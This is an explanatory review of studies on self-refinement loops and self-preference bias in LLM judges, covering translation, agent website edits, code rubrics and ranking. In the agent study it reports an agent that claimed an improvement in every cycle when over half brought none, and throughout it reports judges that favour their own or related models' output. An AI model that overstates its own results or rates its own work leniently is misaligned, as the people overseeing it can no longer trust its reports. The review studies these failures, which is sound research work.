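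It rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed down. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on all the good feedback it got. After ten attempts, the best models were still 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and 3–8% below it on GPQA (difficult science questions). A second model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made on four of the tasks, both with and without extended reasoning. It blamed a failure to use clear and accurate feedback for between 62.8% and 100% of them, and two human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. (The 100% figures are less dramatic than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so few can have remained unsolved.)

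On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out. By contrast, models wavered when Zhang and colleagues merely asked them to reconsider. Jiang and colleagues found no link between the repetition and the model's confidence or its familiarity with the subject. It helped to discard answers the model had already tried, but this did not close the gap.

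Detailed feedback still helped Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with it, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Many repairs therefore need an accurate critic, but an accurate critic does not guarantee them, and the two good rewrites in the mouse example probably make repair look more reliable than it is.

### Larger models

The other remedy in the 2024 study is a larger model. Xu and colleagues ran the loop on Yoruba with LLaMA2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' bias kept growing. The researchers concluded that larger models judge their own output more accurately and so are better able to correct it.

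The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model family on one language pair. The results don't establish the second half, because they cover only bias and skewness for the three model sizes, not whether the 70-billion-parameter version's translations improved. Bias also stops growing when a loop stops accepting rewrites. On the word task, GPT-4 started with a higher bias than the weaker GPT-3.5.

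Larger models do seem better at the repair itself. In the 2026 feedback experiment, the large model resolved 70% of issues without feedback, while the small model resolved 53% with it. Whether a stronger critic can replace an outside check is a separate question. A recent experiment compared the two in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

### A stronger judge or an outside check

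Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: a clear sign-up button or link, the page size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each cycle, the agent made one change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it.

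There were three evaluators. Self-evaluation relied on the agent's own account of the change. A stronger model, acting as judge, read the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change that lacked evidence. The outside check kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

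| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them there was none. In one self-evaluation run, for example, removing needless steps and rewriting the landing page raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial, all standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91.

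The stronger judge was clearly better than self-evaluation, but it still passed four of the ten harmful changes it saw and rejected three of the eight helpful ones. Its reasons were mostly sensible, but it could not know how the simulated users would respond. Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the pages, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. Half of the changes that self-evaluation accepted still achieved nothing, because the self-evaluator never checked the agent's claims against the requirements.

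The outside check's zero is true by definition because the simulator both decided which changes to keep and measured the result. The study is also a small pilot with one agent, and its designers chose how strongly each feature affects sign-ups, so the percentages are weak evidence about real websites. An outside check is limited by what it measures. The simulator rewarded removing an email verification step, a change the judge had rejected because it would merely inflate the count with unverified users.

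The contrast between the two tasks is more informative than the error rates, because the judge was equally capable in both. Translation falls somewhere between them. A critic that reads Yoruba well can find nearly everything it needs in the Yoruba sentence, so a more capable model can be a better judge of its own translation. But however well the judge read a web page, it could not have known that a testimonial would reduce sign-ups among these simulated users.

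## Whether inflated self-scores show favouritism or weak judgement

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the degree to which a model favours its own text. But their statistic compares the score a model gives its own text with that text's true quality, not with the scores it gives other authors. A model that scored every translation eight points too high, whoever wrote it, would have a self-bias of 8, about the same as GPT-4's on its first Yoruba translations, without favouring itself at all. A model that underrated everyone else's translations by six points and its own by one would favour itself by five points, yet its self-bias would be -1.

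To test a judge for favouritism, researchers have to compare how it rates its own work with how it rates work of equal quality by another author. If it favours its own, they usually call this self-preference. The refinement loop can also go wrong without self-preference, if the judge cannot recognise a bad translation. Hiding the author's identity, or having a different model of the same ability do the judging, might cure favouritism but would do little for weak judgement. Most of the later evidence points to weak judgement, though some models do show real self-preference.

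### The paraphrase test

The 2024 study came closest to this comparison in a small experiment on style. Madlad400-10b, a separate translation system, translated 100 Yoruba sentences into English, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored the results. Each model then reworded the translations in its own style, without trying to improve them, and scored its paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but all three models' bias rose after paraphrasing. (The paper calls this an increased bias "against" the paraphrases, by which it means that the scores were more inflated.)

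Weak judgement, rather than favouritism, could explain why GPT-4 and Gemini underrated Madlad's translations and overrated their own. A judge that cannot tell good translations from bad ones may give them all a middling score. If it gives every translation -8, it underrates one worth -4 and overrates one worth -15, regardless of which model produced them. The underrating therefore suggests favouritism only if Madlad's translations were about as good as the models' own, and Xu and colleagues did not match the two sets for quality.

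The rise in bias is also ambiguous, because the paraphrases were worse than the originals. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to this loss of quality, which the models mistook for an improvement. A judge that missed the loss would overrate anyone's paraphrases, and smoother English could explain the higher scores. An obvious check was to have GPT-4 score Gemini's paraphrases and Gemini score GPT-4's. Without that comparison, the test doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that models favour text in their own style.

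### Equally wrong answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea of favouritism. It examines studies in which a model chooses the better of two answers to a question, one of them its own. Careful studies of this kind count only the cases where the model's own answer is worse, so that choosing it must be a mistake. But these are also the questions that the model could not answer well, so it may be bad at judging any answer to them.

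Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference answer. For a question x, the self-preference of judge J is:

Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

Here s is the probability that J votes for the first of the two answers listed, o_J is J's own answer, o_K is the other model's answer, and o_R is the better reference answer. The test averages this difference over all suitable questions.

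Suppose the judge and another model both get a geometry problem wrong. The judge has a 45% chance of picking its own wrong answer over the correct one, and a 40% chance of picking the other model's wrong answer over the correct one. Self-preference is 45% under the older method, but under the new one it is the difference, 5 percentage points. A judge that votes at random would score 50% under the older method and zero under the new one.

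Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, translation | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, translation | 23.3% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, competition mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
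| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | -22.8 points |

The paper describes its two main figures inconsistently. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that the surviving half contained nearly all of the self-preference. According to the introduction and conclusion, however, weak judgement accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 10.4% is left. The full results support this second reading. Measured self-preference falls by an average of 89.6% across the 50 results outside news summarisation, and by about 93% with the four summarisation results included. The 51% is the share of results that remain significant, 28 out of 54.

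Even in this sense, the 89.6% figure needs careful interpretation. The older measure counted every wrong vote for the judge's own answer as self-preference, so it started high and had room for a large drop. The average also includes models that became biased against themselves after the correction, and these offset models that still substantially preferred their own answers. Several of the larger models still favoured their own wrong answers by around 20 points.

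Answers matched by outcome are not necessarily equally bad. GPT-4's negative result may be partly due to comparison models such as DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and may have written better summaries. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by using only comparison answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, or only models of similar ability. The overall findings held, though with more statistical noise.

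The four studies do not include the 2024 paper, and votes cannot test its scores directly, because a judge that adds eight points to both candidates still votes the same way. But the translation results for German and English make it less likely that favouritism explains much of an eight-point inflation in Yoruba, which models know less well.

### When every model ranks itself first

Wenda Xu returned to the subject at Google, without Wang, and the results look much more like favouritism. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write test sentences, translate them and grade all three models' translations. Since there was no human score, they used the other models' opinion in its place:

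Bias = the rank a model gives itself − the average rank the other models give it

A rank of 1 is best, so a negative number means that the model ranks itself higher than the others do. The averages below cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. (They are all under 2 because many translations tied.)

| Translations by | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT-4.1 | Ranked by Claude |
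|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model ranked itself first. Gemini's bias is 1.222 minus the average of 1.509 and 1.457, or -0.261. GPT-4.1's bias is -0.294 and Claude's is -0.550. General leniency cannot produce this pattern, because raising every score equally leaves the ranks unchanged.

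Some of the advantage comes from the test sentences, which tended to suit the model that wrote them. Under an independent metric, the models still did better on their own tests, by 0.124, 0.239 and 0.093 ranks. The experiment relevant to favouritism used sentences written by people, so the models only translated and judged. The biases there were -0.302 for Gemini, -0.443 for GPT-4.1 and -0.303 for Claude.

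This is better evidence of self-preference than anything in the 2024 paper, but it does not control for quality. The other two models' judgements are a weak substitute for a true measure of quality, particularly if each also favours its own output.

The bias also nearly disappeared in the other direction, from English into Bemba and Aymara, where the judging-only figures were -0.11, 0.05 and 0.10. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the repetitive sentences that models write in languages they know poorly. That cannot be the explanation here, because people wrote these sentences.

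Shared mistakes are a more likely cause. A model that misreads a Bemba word will mistranslate it, and will probably misread it the same way when grading the translation. It has a better chance of catching another model's mistake. It would misread much less in an English source. Such a judge ranks its own work above equally bad work by others, which meets the definition of self-preference, but it does so because it knows too little Bemba. The models may also recognise their own style more easily in English than in Bemba.

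### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown quality by giving twelve judges yes-or-no criteria whose correct answers they determined by computer, such as whether a text has no commas or whether a program passes a particular test. They measured how often each judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs. A judge that is equally lenient to both gets a ratio of 1.

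On instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to be statistically significant. The differences were much larger for code.

| Judge | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for code by models of the same family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
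| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 |

GPT-5's ratio is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and its own failures are probably harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74 among the hardest programs, so general difficulty explains only part of it.

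Shared mistakes could explain much of the rest. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it will write code that fails a test and then predict that the code passes. Grouping problems by average difficulty does not remove this effect, because a problem may be hard for GPT-5 in particular.

There is also some evidence that it matters whether a judge recognises its own output. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges whether each output was their own. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. But a judge might identify any code that looks right to it as its own, and pass it for the same reason.

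The rubric study therefore supports self-preference as a pattern of behaviour but does not establish its cause. Not every judge showed the pattern, either. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5's scores gave its own answers a relative bonus of nearly five points out of 100, while the two Llama judges scored their own answers more harshly than other models'.

### Labels without favourites, and a shared taste

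A judge can also learn from the prompt who wrote something. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated this information from style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did so thirty times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because the elements were ready-made sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them.

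Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The average self-preference across all ten judges stayed at 0.18 points, but it fell to about zero without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A separate analysis of all ten judges found no significant average effect, but the judges varied considerably, so some may favour themselves while others do the reverse.

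Chae and colleagues took selections of similar quality and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whether or not it was true, and the real author made no difference. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores.

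This is evidence of an odd kind of favouritism, towards whatever text the prompt presents as the model's own. It also fits Tsui's "blind spot" for errors in a model's own text. In the 2024 loop, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the critic received a source sentence and a translation with no mention of an author, so authorship labels probably contributed little to the inflated scores. They could matter more in an ordinary chat, where the model's answer appears as its own earlier turn.

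Models may also prefer a kind of writing that they all produce. Laurito and colleagues showed in 2025 that models choosing between two descriptions of a product, paper or film prefer a model-written one far more often than people do. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed their data, in which five models each judged descriptions by all five. He measured how much each judge favoured its own descriptions after allowing for how appealing each model's descriptions were and how much the judge liked model-written text in general.

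Self-preference added 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. The data would very probably have shown a self-preference of five points. But the models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business.

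A shared taste could plausibly explain the result of the paraphrase test, since GPT-4 might have liked any model's rewording. It may also explain a recent result from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard expected of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

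The human work was better, so the models were wrong to prefer their own, and the problem evidently persists in models newer than those of 2024. But the comparison didn't include other models' work, so the cause could be self-preference, a general preference for model-written text, or a failure to see what made the human work better. The models also struggled to identify the key findings in research tasks, which makes the last explanation quite likely.

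### Bias towards related models

The 2024 paper left open whether models also overrate related models, such as those with similar training, those from the same family, and those trained on another model's outputs. Models now seem to overrate others in their family in many cases, but not all. In the code test, most judges were more lenient towards related models than towards unrelated ones, often by nearly as much as towards themselves. Żatuchin also cites two 2026 studies, by Awuni and colleagues and by Philipp and colleagues, that found advantages of 3.4 to 11.5 points for models related to the judge.

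There is less evidence against this. Żatuchin found no such advantage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one pair of models is not enough to settle the question. Roytburg and colleagues removed related models from their comparison answers, and the results barely changed. If models strongly favoured related models, the removal should have made self-preference look larger.

Pombal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated. None of these researchers isolated the effect of sharing pretraining data or methods, as models in the same family tend to do.

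Models from the same family probably also make some of the same mistakes, so a model that judges a related model's work leniently isn't necessarily showing favouritism. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient towards GPT-5's faulty code than towards its own, perhaps because GPT-5's errors are harder to spot. Whatever the cause, a model from the same family is a poor choice of independent critic.
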